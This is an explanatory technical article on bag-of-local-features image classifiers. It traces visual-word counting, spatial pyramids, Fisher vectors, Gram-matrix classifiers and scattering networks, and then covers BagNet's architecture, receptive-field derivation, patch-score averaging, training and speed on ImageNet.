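# Bag-of-local-features networks and how little global structure ImageNet accuracy requires

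## What ImageNet accuracy measures and how a network gathers evidence across an image

A bag-of-local-features network is an image classifier that scores small squares of a photograph one at a time and averages the scores, ignoring where each square lies. Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced the best-known example, BagNet, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*. They found that it came close to well-known deep networks on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition. People recognise objects mainly by their overall shape, so the result raised the question of how much of that shape a network needs to use to do well on ImageNet. Similar designs later served as defences against adversarial patches, which are confined image regions whose pixels an attacker may set freely.

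### ImageNet-1K and its two accuracy figures

ImageNet is a collection of photographs from Flickr and other web sources, which its makers sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. Most research uses a subset, ImageNet-1K, which comes from an annual recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version in use since 2012. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, and each image has exactly one of 1,000 labels. No class contains another, but many are closely related (120 are breeds of dog). The labelled object tends to be large, filling 35.8% of the picture in the average class.

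A classifier ranks the 1,000 classes for each image. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose label comes first in that ranking, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among the first five. The organisers adopted top-5 accuracy because each image has only one label but may show several objects. If a photograph labelled "strawberry" also shows an apple, nothing in the image indicates which of the two is the label. With five guesses, the classifier can name both.

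Top-1 and top-5 accuracy are very different numbers. *StableTTA* (2026) gives AlexNet, the design behind the winning entry of 2012, baseline scores of 56.5% top-1 and 79.1% top-5. Accuracy also depends on training. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network on which BagNet is modelled, gets 76.1% top-1 with the trained weights that *MAPS* (2026) lists, and 80.3% with the weights that Karjauv (2026) tested in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*. A comparison between two networks therefore means little unless the measure and the training are similar.

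Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) report in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* that the ImageNet contest's winning top-5 error was below 3% by 2018, compared with roughly 5.1% for people. Top-1 accuracy is now the usual measure. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% top-1 accuracy for a network trained from scratch on ImageNet-1K, half a percentage point above the best earlier convolutional network.

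At this level the labels become a problem. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set with trained annotators and found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. One photograph of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier". A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show objects from none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The contest organisers had found only five errors when they spot-checked 1,500 test images. EVA-02, the strongest model that Volkov and colleagues tested, still matches the original labels on 91.3% of the images that show an ImageNet class.

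ImageNet accuracy measures how often a network's output agrees with the one label recorded for each photograph, regardless of how the network reached it. A network that predicts "mountain bike" from a strip of tyre tread scores as well as one that uses the whole bike.

### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network takes the brightness and colour values of an image's pixels as input. A convolution slides a small window, often three pixels by three, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the values under the window at each position. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, call this an inherently local process. Training sets the weights, which together form a filter. The same weights apply at every position, so a filter that responds to a dark-to-light edge does so wherever the edge occurs.

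A layer applies many such filters side by side, and the next layer slides its own windows over the results. A non-linear step between layers, commonly setting negative values to zero, keeps the stack from reducing to a single weighted sum. After enough layers, each position on a coarse grid holds a list of numbers, one per filter. This list is the feature vector, or feature, at that position.

How much of the photograph can affect one feature? That region is the feature's receptive field, and it grows with every layer whose window is wider than one position. For a plain stack of $L$ layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width as

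$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the window in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its window moves at each step. Two layers with three-wide windows and stride 1 give a receptive field of 5 pixels, and a third such layer makes it 7. If the first layer moves two pixels at a time, two layers already reach 7. Windows one position wide add nothing, however many layers of them there are, so a designer can make a network deep and still keep its receptive field small.

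Standard networks have large receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues give widths of 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16 (a 16-layer network from 2014) and 483 for ResNet-50. The usual input image is 224 pixels wide, so a feature near the middle of ResNet-50's final grid can in principle depend on every pixel. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and that only a fraction of the theoretical field has real influence. The figure of 483 is therefore an upper limit on the width that a ResNet-50 feature uses.

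ResNet-50 turns a 224×224-pixel image into a seven-by-seven grid of feature vectors. Global average pooling averages these 49 vectors into one. For each class, a linear classifier then computes a weighted sum of that vector's entries plus a constant. This sum is the class's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. The conversion keeps the classes in the same order, so top-1 and top-5 accuracy depend only on which logits are largest.

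Averaging and weighted sums are both linear operations, which means that a network can do them in either order and get the same answer. In Karjauv's notation, slightly condensed, with $h_i$ for the feature vector at position $i$, $N$ for the number of positions, and $\Theta$ and $b$ for the classifier's weights and constants, the logits $z$ are

$$z = \Theta^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\Big) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\Theta^{\top} h_i + b\big)$$

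The right-hand side applies the classifier at each position and then averages the scores. These per-position scores are called local logits, or patch evidence.

Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle leaning against a brick wall, and the grid has four positions. The local logits for "bicycle" are 8 at the front wheel, 8 at the back wheel, 4 at the frame and −4 at the bare wall. The image's bicycle logit is their average, 4, and the network predicts "bicycle" if no other class has a higher average. If a wider shot adds three more positions of bare wall, also at −4 each, the average drops to about 0.6. Karjauv points to this dilution as one way a classifier can get an image wrong while the grid still contains the evidence for the right class.

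A network with global average pooling may still use the arrangement of parts in an image. The averaging discards position, but each feature vector may already reflect a large part of the picture before this step, and so may carry information about how the parts are arranged. Receptive fields in convolutional networks overlap heavily. Vision transformers mix information further, since they cut the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with others through self-attention.

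Karjauv checked how often at least one background position had the correct class as its top local score. For the two networks with self-attention, this happened in about 90% of images. When Karjauv covered the object, the figure fell to between 36% and 38%. Much of the evidence at those background positions had therefore come from the object, which shows that a local logit can depend on pixels well outside its position on the grid. The figures for the three convolutional networks started lower, at 35% to 55%, and fell less.

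### Texture, local shape and global shape

Three kinds of visual cue come up often in this literature. Texture is a surface pattern, such as brickwork, fur or tyre tread, whose elements repeat without having fixed positions. Local shape is the form of a short stretch of contour, such as the curve of a rim or the angle where two tubes meet. Global shape is how the parts of an object are arranged relative to one another across the whole object.

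Global shape is the most abstract of these. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues use the example of a square made of small green dots. The arrangement of the dots makes it a square, and marks of any other kind or color in the same arrangement would also form one. Local shape is more concrete and easier for a filter to detect. When Baker, Lu and colleagues showed networks outline drawings, the networks gave the correct label for a tandem bicycle a probability above chance, though too low to count as a correct answer. The researchers suggested that the constant curvature of the wheels might explain this. That curvature is a shape cue, but a drawing of a single wheel would also contain it.

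The distinction between texture and shape is therefore not the same as the one between local and global. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and concluded that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, though modern training and newer architectures reduce that reliance considerably. A network that relies more on shape than on texture may still not use global shape at all.

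### Range, order and interaction

"Global structure" is an even less precise term, and a model can lack it in at least three ways. A photograph 224 pixels wide might show a bicycle that spans 180 pixels, where each wheel is about 70 pixels across.

**Range** is the size of the image region that can affect one feature. A 33-pixel window on the bicycle's front wheel covers an arc of tyre and a few spokes. An 80-pixel window can hold the entire wheel, but a window must be about 180 pixels wide to hold both wheels and the frame. In a model with short range, no single feature covers the whole bicycle.

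**Order** is whether the positions of features matter. Suppose someone cuts out the two wheels in a picture of a bicycle and pastes them side by side above the saddle. A model that ignores order gives the altered picture the same bicycle score as the original if its set of local features is unchanged. In practice, the cuts make new edges, and Brendel and Bethge note that overlapping receptive fields make it difficult to scramble an image without altering its features.

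**Interaction** is whether distant parts combine non-linearly: does a wheel count for more when there is also a frame? One can find out by covering parts up. Write $\Delta$ for the drop in the bicycle logit when a part disappears. Without interaction,

$$\Delta(\text{wheel and frame}) = \Delta(\text{wheel}) + \Delta(\text{frame})$$

so if covering the wheel costs 2 and covering the frame costs 1, covering both costs 3. A network that requires both parts behaves differently. Covering either one might cost 4, and covering both might still cost only 4, because the first loss has already removed everything there was to lose.

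Brendel and Bethge point out that if a model only adds up local evidence, with no interaction between parts of the image, an image containing only five unconnected wheels would be better evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. With the toy numbers from the brick wall, a picture with a wheel at every position averages 8, twice the score of the real bicycle, because the sum doesn't require a frame.

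A model can have order, interaction or long range without having the others. A small-window model with separate weights for each position has order without long range. A wheel at the lower left counts in favour of "bicycle" and a wheel at the top does not, but the contributions are still added together. A model that counts small features over the whole image and feeds the counts to a non-linear classifier has interaction without order. It can require both a wheel and a frame, but not that the frame be between the wheels. A model that averages the scores of 180-pixel windows has long range but ignores how the windows are positioned relative to one another.

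All of this applies only beyond the edge of a feature's window. Inside the window, the feature is the output of a deep non-linear network and can be arbitrarily sensitive to how the spokes meet the rim. Lengthening the range therefore also allows order and interaction to matter within a single feature. An ordinary network such as ResNet-50 has a receptive field wide enough for all three properties, but experiments are needed to find out whether the trained network makes much use of them.

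Accuracy figures alone do not show whether ImageNet requires a large receptive field. Araujo and colleagues plotted top-1 accuracy against receptive field size for twelve networks and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the size. They conjectured that a large receptive field is necessary for high accuracy, though not sufficient. But the networks also differed in depth, width and other ways, and they asked for experiments that would vary the receptive field more directly. Earlier the same year, Brendel and Bethge had concluded that local features are enough for ImageNet. A better way to find out which of range, order and interaction high accuracy requires is to remove one of them, keep the rest of the network as close as possible to the original, and measure how much accuracy falls.

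## Counting visual words, and first signs that deep networks do something similar (2004–2018)

Image classifiers that ignore the arrangement of parts are older than deep networks. In 2004 Csurka, Dance and colleagues, in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, borrowed a method from text classification. A program can often tell a recipe from a sports report by counting the words in each, regardless of their order. Csurka and colleagues did the same with small regions of photographs. The resulting description, called a bag of features, records which local features occur in an image and how often, but not where.

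### From image regions to word counts

The method first detects regions where brightness changes sharply, such as corners. It fits an ellipse to each region and stretches the ellipse into a circle, so that a surface seen at an angle gives roughly the same region as it would if seen head-on. In the 1,776 photographs that Csurka and colleagues used, it found about 640,000 regions, or about 360 per image.

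The next step is to describe each region with SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform. SIFT divides the region into a four-by-four grid and measures how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions in every cell, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. The grid keeps the rough layout inside each region, so the method loses only the layout of the regions relative to one another.

The k-means algorithm then sorts the descriptions from the training images into clusters. It assigns each description to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. The final centres are the "visual words". They need not correspond to anything with a name, such as an eye or a car wheel. Csurka and colleagues compared vocabularies by their image classification error and chose 1,000 words because going up to 2,500 barely reduced it.

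For a new image, the program finds the nearest visual word for each region and counts how often each word occurs. A classifier then labels the image using only these counts.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, and a linear classifier for "bicycle" has learned a weight for each. Two photographs have ten regions each:

| | Tyre curve | Spoke crossing | Brick corner | Leaf | Bicycle score |
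|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +2 | +2 | −1 | −1 | |
| Bicycle against a wall | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 + 6 − 3 − 0 = 11 |
| Ivy on a wall | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 + 0 − 5 − 4 = −7 |

A positive score means "bicycle". The tyre curve in the ivy photograph might be a bent stem that was closest to that word. Rearranging the ten regions of the first photograph without damaging any of them would leave the counts at 4, 3, 3 and 0 and the score at 11. Assigning each region the weight of its word and adding up the ten weights also gives 11. A linear classifier on word counts therefore adds up local scores, much as a network with global average pooling averages its local logits.

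Csurka and colleagues tested the method on seven classes: faces, buildings, trees, cars, phones, bikes and books. Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats every word as independent evidence, got 28% of the images wrong. A support vector machine (SVM), which finds the weights that separate two classes by the widest margin, got 15% wrong without using any information about order. They also tried quadratic and cubic SVMs, which allow interaction between the counts. The linear version did best on every class except cars, so interaction between parts brought no general gain on this small dataset.

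Some of that success may have come from the background, since most of the detected regions lay there in some of the photographs the method classified correctly. Csurka and colleagues also expected the approach to work less well as the number of categories grew, and thought it would then need geometric information. Three years later, the method still worked well on larger collections. Zhang, Marszalek and colleagues (2007), in *Local features and kernels for classification of texture and object categories*, tested distributions of local features on four texture and five object databases and beat the best published results on most of them.

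### Spatial pyramids and Fisher vectors

In 2006 Lazebnik, Schmid and Ponce, in *Beyond Bags of Features*, put some of the order back. Their spatial pyramid counts visual words over the whole image, then separately in each quarter, then in each of 16 cells. To compare two images, it counts how many regions with the same word fall into the same cell, and gives more weight to matches in small cells. With just two levels, the similarity for one word is

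$$\kappa = \tfrac{1}{2} I_0 + \tfrac{1}{2} I_1$$

where $I_0$ is the number of matches over the whole image and $I_1$ the number within quarters. Say the bicycle photograph has two tyre curves at the lower left and two at the lower right. A second photograph with its wheels in the same quarters has four matches at both levels, so $\kappa = 4$. A rearranged copy with all four curves at the upper left has $I_0 = 4$ but $I_1 = 0$, so $\kappa = 2$. A plain bag of features can't tell the two apart.

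On 15 kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and forests, a three-level pyramid raised accuracy from 72.2% to 81.1% with 200 visual words. Doubling the vocabulary without a pyramid gave only 74.8%. Position mattered more when the features were poor. With 16 types of edge point in place of SIFT words, a four-level pyramid raised accuracy from 45.3% to 66.8%. This suggests that spatial order and rich local features can partly substitute for each other. With SIFT words, an eight-by-eight grid used alone did worse than a four-by-four grid, because too few features matched within its small cells.

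The pyramid also records spatial order only crudely. It captures where a feature lies in the frame, which suits scenes with sky at the top and road at the bottom, but it doesn't directly capture where features lie relative to each other, such as a wheel and a saddle.

Fisher vectors improved the counting itself. A word count treats every region assigned to "tyre curve" as identical, however well or badly it fits the word. In a Fisher vector, each word is a bell-shaped cloud of descriptions with a centre and a spread, and the vector records how the regions in an image differ from both. Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues (2013), in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, give the part that concerns the centre of word $k$ as

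$$G_k = \frac{1}{T\sqrt{w_k}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma_t(k)\,\frac{x_t - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $x_t$ is the description of region $t$, $T$ is the number of regions, and $\gamma_t(k)$ is the degree to which region $t$ belongs to word $k$. Word $k$ has centre $\mu_k$, spread $\sigma_k$ and overall frequency $w_k$. If the tyre curves in a photograph are all a little tighter than usual, $G_k$ reflects the difference. The formula is still a sum over regions, so their order doesn't affect the result.

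With 256 visual words and local descriptions of 64 numbers each, a Fisher vector has 32,768 entries, while a bag of features has only 256. Sánchez and colleagues compared the two on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of about 10,000 images and 20 classes. Its measure, average precision, is high when a classifier ranks the images that contain a class above those that don't. Bags of features scored 46.9% and Fisher vectors 61.8%. The advantage of Fisher vectors was smaller when both had the same length.

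Sánchez and colleagues encoded position with a coarse pyramid, made up of the whole image and three horizontal stripes, and removing it lowered the score from 61.8% to 59.6%. A much larger gain came from taking the square root of the size of each entry, which dampens patterns that repeat many times in one image. Perronnin, Sanchez and Mensink (2010) had proposed this step in *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large Scale Image Classification*. Added alone to the basic Fisher vector, it raised the score by 8.3 points, compared with 1.9 for the pyramid. It also introduces a little interaction, because the tenth brick corner now adds less than the first, but the value of a wheel still doesn't depend on the presence of a frame.

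Sánchez and colleagues dropped the pyramid to save computation in their experiments on the 2010 ImageNet contest data, which also had 1,000 classes. Even a small Fisher vector with 16 words, built from SIFT and color descriptions, reached 64.2% top-5 accuracy with no record of position. Brendel and Bethge put the best results of the whole family at up to 75%. That fits the 74.3% that Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko list for Fisher vectors with a linear SVM on the 2012 data in *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017). They also list 78.4% for a version with a small neural network as its classifier. Both systems used some information about position, so these figures are not quite what unordered regions can achieve alone.

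### AlexNet and the idea of parts and wholes

AlexNet replaced hand-designed descriptions with filters learned from labelled photographs. In the comparison by Oyallon and colleagues, it reaches 80.1% top-5 accuracy, nearly six points above Fisher vectors with a linear SVM. Deeper networks soon did better, with 88.7% for VGG-16 and 94.2% for a 200-layer ResNet in the same comparison.

AlexNet changed several things at once, so the jump in accuracy in 2012 did not show which of them the older methods had been missing. Its features were learned and had a longer range. A feature in the second layer already covered 32 pixels, and those in the last convolutional layer covered far more. Its fully connected final layers had separate weights for each position and combined the positions non-linearly, so the network could use both the spatial arrangement of features and interactions between them.

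A popular explanation of how deep networks recognize objects was that early layers detect edges, middle layers combine edges into parts such as wheels and car windows, and late layers combine the parts into a car. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) call this the "shape hypothesis" in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* and trace it through several influential papers. For instance, Yann LeCun and colleagues wrote in 2015 that later layers detect objects as combinations of familiar parts.

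Some evidence supported the shape hypothesis. Visualisations of late layers often highlighted object parts, and Kubilius and colleagues concluded in 2016, after many comparisons with people, that networks implicitly learn human-like representations of shape. But a bag-of-features model can also use a feature that responds to a wheel. The shape hypothesis also requires the network to use how the wheels and frame fit together. In the same year, Ballester and de Araújo found that standard networks were bad at recognising sketches, which keep an object's shape but lack its texture. However, sketches look very different from training photographs, which could also explain the result.

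### Gram matrices: recognition without positions

Stronger evidence against the shape hypothesis came from work on generating textures. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to produce new samples of a texture, such as a patch of pebbles, from one example. They passed the example through VGG-19, a 19-layer relative of VGG-16 trained to recognise objects, and summarised each layer's output in a Gram matrix:

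$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

Here $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$, so $G_{ij}$ is large when filters $i$ and $j$ respond strongly at the same positions. The program then started from an image of random noise and adjusted the pixels until the image had nearly the same Gram matrices as the example.

The matrix discards position because it sums over $k$. Shuffling the positions changes the order of the terms in the sum but not their total. In matrix form, shuffling multiplies $F$ by a permutation matrix $P$, and

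$$(FP)(FP)^{\top} = F P P^{\top} F^{\top} = F F^{\top} = G$$

The Gram matrix is richer than a word count because it records which features occur together, though not where. If a curve filter and a spoke filter both respond with 1, 1, 0, 0 at four positions, their Gram entry is 2. If the spoke filter responds with 0, 0, 1, 1 instead, the entry is 0, even though each filter still responds at two positions.

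Gatys and colleagues also applied the method to an ordinary ImageNet photograph. The output kept small pieces of the picture intact but scattered them. When they also matched deeper layers, the intact pieces grew, consistent with those layers' larger receptive fields.

They then tested how much information about objects the Gram matrices retain. For each layer, they computed the Gram matrices of the ImageNet training images and trained a linear classifier on them. Top-5 accuracy rose from layer to layer and reached 87.7% at the last pooling layer, compared with 88.6% for the complete VGG-19 on the same image crops. VGG-19's fully connected layers can use the position of every feature, but replacing them with a linear classifier on Gram matrices, which contain no positions, lowered accuracy by less than one point.

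The classifier also had no interaction between positions. With a weight $w_{ij}$ for each entry of the matrix, a class score is, apart from a constant,

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} G_{ij} = \sum_k \Big( \sum_{i,j} w_{ij} F_{ik} F_{jk} \Big)$$

The term in brackets depends only on the features at position $k$, so the Gram classifier also adds up local scores, although each score can depend on pairs of features at its position.

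The experiment did not limit how much of the image each feature could draw on. The last features of VGG-19 have even larger receptive fields than those of VGG-16, so, as with global average pooling, each one may carry information about how the parts are arranged. Some information about position also remained. Gatys and colleagues noticed that a yellow box near the lower left of one source image reappeared near the lower left of the synthetic versions. They found filters that respond only along the image border, possibly because the network pads its input there with zeros.

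The quality of the synthetic textures is weaker evidence about object recognition than the classifier's accuracy. *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) shows that a single layer of random filters is enough for good textures if the network has a suitable design. Gatys and colleagues had concluded that synthesis needed trained filters, because it failed when they gave VGG-19's architecture random weights. A convincing texture therefore reveals little about what a network has learned from ImageNet. A trained network's response to such images is more informative. According to Geirhos and colleagues, Gatys and colleagues reported in 2017 that networks can still classify photographs after texture synthesis destroys their global shape, and Brendel and Bethge later measured this for VGG-16.

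Pooling of this kind also worked when networks were trained with it from the start. *Bilinear* networks multiply pairs of features at each position and sum the products over the image, as in a Gram matrix. *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Texture Representations* (2015) reports that bilinear networks trained from scratch were more accurate than the corresponding networks with fully connected layers.

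### Scattering networks: short range until the last layers

Oyallon and colleagues instead restricted the spatial range of the features. They replaced the early layers of a network with a scattering transform, a fixed, unlearned sequence of operations. The transform filters the image with wavelets (small wave patterns at several scales and angles), takes the size of each response, and averages it over a local window. A second round of wavelets recovers detail that the averaging would lose.

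With windows of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-pixel image became a 14-by-14 grid of descriptions, each with 1,251 numbers. Three learned layers with windows one position wide then processed each description separately, so the receptive field stayed at 16 pixels. (Brendel and Bethge give it as 14 pixels, but 14 is the width of the grid.) Fully connected layers then combined the positions.

This network scored 57.0% top-1 and 79.6% top-5, compared with AlexNet's 56.9% and 80.1%. Features from squares 16 pixels wide, less than a tenth of the image's width, performed about as well as features that covered most of the image. Oyallon and colleagues took this to suggest that a network needs context only in its very last layers to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

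By 2017, AlexNet's accuracy was no longer high. When Oyallon and colleagues put a ten-layer ResNet on top of a scattering transform, so that learned filters could combine neighbouring positions, top-5 accuracy rose nine points to 88.6%. Part of that gain may come from the greater depth and other design changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of spatial range.

The scattering network with 16-pixel features also kept order and interaction in its fully connected layers. The Gram classifier had neither across positions, but it used long-range features. Testing whether ImageNet requires order, interaction or long-range features took a network that lacked all three, which Brendel and Bethge built with BagNet.

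## BagNet: a deep network that sees only small patches (2019)

BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which Brendel and Bethge replaced most of the 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions. A 1×1 convolution takes its input from a single position, so each of the network's final features depends on only a small square of the image, even though the network is about as deep as before. The square is 9 pixels wide in BagNet-9, 17 in BagNet-17 and 33 in BagNet-33.

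For each patch, the network computes a feature vector with 2,048 entries, as many as in ResNet-50. A linear classifier turns each vector into 1,000 class scores, and the network averages these scores over all patches to get the image's logits. A linear classifier on a classic bag of features also adds up one score per region, but it takes that score from a fixed list of weights, one per visual word. BagNet uses a deep network instead of visual words to compute each patch's score, so two patches that k-means would put in the same cluster can get very different scores.

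BagNet can process a whole image in one pass, so users don't have to cut it into patches first. Brendel explains in *bag-of-local-features-models*, the public code for BagNet, that the two methods are equivalent. The weights are the same at every position, so neighbouring patches can share the computation for the pixels they have in common.

### Deriving the patch sizes

ResNet-50 has an opening stage followed by 16 blocks, in groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3. Each block contains a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution and another 1×1 convolution, and a shortcut adds the block's input to its output. Only the 3×3 convolution widens the receptive field. BagNet-33 keeps it in the first block of each group and replaces it with a 1×1 convolution in the other 12 blocks. BagNet-17 also replaces the remaining 3×3 convolution in the fourth group, and BagNet-9 replaces those in both the third and fourth groups.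 In the opening stage, BagNet uses a single 3×3 convolution in place of ResNet-50's 7×7 convolution and the pooling step after it.

The receptive-field formula of Araujo and colleagues can be worked through one layer at a time with two running numbers: the width so far, $r$, and the accumulated stride, $j$, which is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions on the current grid. Both start at 1. A layer with a window $k$ positions wide and a stride of $s$ changes them as follows:

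$$r \leftarrow r + (k-1)\,j, \qquad j \leftarrow j\,s$$

The first rule holds because the centres of the outermost positions in the window are $k-1$ steps apart, and each step is $j$ pixels long. A 1×1 convolution has $k-1=0$ and leaves $r$ alone. For BagNet-33, that leaves five layers to count:

| Layer with a 3×3 window | Stride | $j$ before the layer | $r$ after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stage | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 |
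| Group 1, first block | 2 | 1 | 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 |
| Group 2, first block | 2 | 2 | 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 |
| Group 3, first block | 2 | 4 | 9 + 2 × 4 = 17 |
| Group 4, first block | 1 | 8 | 17 + 2 × 8 = 33 |

BagNet-9 stops widening after the third row and BagNet-17 after the fourth. (In their conference abstract, Brendel and Bethge give the larger sizes as 16 and 32 pixels, which are rounded figures.)

Work by other groups agrees with these layers and strides. *Needles in Haystacks* (2019), a study of how networks find tiny objects in large images, lists the layers of an adapted BagNet, with the 3×3 windows in the same places. It also includes a version with a 177-pixel receptive field, which is exactly what the recurrence gives if all 16 blocks keep their 3×3 windows and the strides stay as in the table.

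Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, worked with the released BagNet-17 and give its stride as 8 pixels and its final grid as 26 by 26. A 17-pixel window that moves 8 pixels at a time fits across a 224-pixel image

$$\left\lfloor \frac{224-17}{8} \right\rfloor + 1 = 26$$

times, so the figures match. They also imply that the network doesn't pad the image with zeros at its edges, as many networks do. Without padding, a feature has no border from which to work out where in the picture it lies. The same calculation gives a 27-by-27 grid for BagNet-9 and a 24-by-24 grid for BagNet-33.

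berenslab's *BagNets v2*, an updated implementation, notes that the released code starts with an extra convolution that isn't in the published diagram. The update removes it because two successive convolutions with no non-linear step between them are equivalent to one. The extra layer is 1×1, so it doesn't affect the patch size.

ResNet-50's receptive field reaches 483 pixels because the network also shrinks its grid much further. By its last group, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, so each 3×3 window there adds 64 pixels. A 3×3 window in BagNet's last group would add only 16.

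### Averaging features or averaging scores

In practice, networks average the features first and then classify the result once. As with any network that ends in global average pooling and a linear classifier, this gives the same logits as classifying every patch and then averaging the scores, because the classifier's weights and constants are the same for every patch. With $e_{ic}$ for the patch evidence of patch $i$ for class $c$, and $N$ for the number of patches, the image's logit for class $c$ is

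$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_{ic}$$

A small example has four patches, three classes and just two features, "spokes" ($s$) and "slats" ($t$):

| Patch | $s$ | $t$ | Bicycle: $4s-2t$ | Park bench: $-s+4t$ | Unicycle: $3s-t-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a wheel | 3 | 0 | 12 | −3 | 8 |
| Edge of a wheel | 1 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Bench seat | 0 | 2 | −4 | 8 | −3 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
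| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

Averaging the patch scores gives 3 for "bicycle", 1 for "park bench" and 1.5 for "unicycle", so the network predicts "bicycle". Applying the classifier to the average features gives the same scores: 4 × 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 3, −1 + 4 × 0.5 = 1, and 3 × 1 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5.

If the bench seat moves to the top of the picture and the grass to the middle, the rows of the table change places, but the averages stay the same. For any permutation $\pi$ of the patches,

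$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_{\pi(i)c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_{ic}$$

because both sides add the same $N$ numbers.

The two orders give the same result only if every step after the features is linear, so they differ if the network converts each patch's scores to probabilities before averaging. The hub of the wheel, for example, has scores of 12, −3 and 8, which make "bicycle" about 98% probable. Raising the 12 to 24 would add 3 to the image's bicycle logit but would raise the average probability by less than half a percentage point. Xiang and colleagues found that BagNet did not perform well when they trained it to average probabilities or single predictions instead of logits, so very high scores on a few patches seem to matter to how it works.

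Permuting patches is also different from cutting up a photograph, because BagNet's patches overlap, by 9 pixels for BagNet-17 and by 25 for BagNet-33. Suppose someone cuts a 224-pixel image into a four-by-four grid of 56-pixel tiles and shuffles them. Of BagNet-17's 676 patches, 400 lie wholly inside one tile and move with it unchanged, while the other 276 cross a seam and now contain new edges. For BagNet-33, only 144 of the 576 patches lie inside a single tile. A network with no information about order can therefore give a shuffled photograph a different score, so a drop in accuracy after shuffling does not prove that a network uses the arrangement of parts.

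### How one change removes range, order and interaction

ResNet-50 already averages its final features across positions and applies a linear classifier, so it can use the arrangement of parts and the interactions between them only within individual features, each of which can draw on the whole photograph. BagNet limits each feature to a small patch, which also prevents the network from using the arrangement of distant parts or interactions between them.

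Brendel and Bethge state that changes to different parts of an image do not interact in BagNet-$q$ if they are more than $q$ pixels apart. No patch contains two of the changes, so their total effect on any logit is exactly the sum of the effects of making each change alone.

How much of an object fits in a patch depends on the object's size. In the average ImageNet class, the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture. A square object of that size would be about 134 pixels wide, and a 33-pixel patch would cover a quarter of its width and 6% of its area. A bicycle 30 pixels wide in the background of a street scene would fit in one patch, so BagNet-33 could use its whole shape, including the arrangement of its parts.

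### Training

Brendel and Bethge trained BagNet on ImageNet with the default script of Torchvision, a widely used software library. They used stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of images, with batches of 256, a momentum of 0.9 and an initial learning rate of 0.01. They cut the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs (passes through the training set). The script scales each photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops a random 224-pixel square. It otherwise uses little of the elaborate data augmentation that later became common.

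Training uses only the label of the whole photograph, so nobody tells the network which patches show the object. The error measure, $\mathcal{L}$, depends on the patch scores only through their average, and its slope with respect to any one score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial e_{ic}} = \frac{p_c - y_c}{N}$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. Patch $i$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. In a photograph labelled "bicycle", training pushes up the bicycle score of the grass just as hard as that of the spokes. But grass also occurs in photographs of cows, tents and golf balls, where the push goes the other way, and over many images these pushes largely cancel. Spokes occur mostly with a few classes, so their scores for those classes can grow large.

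### Speed

BagNet is slower than ResNet-50, the network it is based on. Brendel and Bethge measured about 155 images per second for each of the three BagNets and 570 for ResNet-50, using batches of 64 images. They attribute the difference to BagNet downsampling the image less. BagNet has about four times as many positions as ResNet-50 in the first group of layers and almost 12 times as many in the last, where BagNet-33 has 576 and ResNet-50 has 49. BagNet's 1×1 convolutions need less computation, but this offsets only part of the increase.

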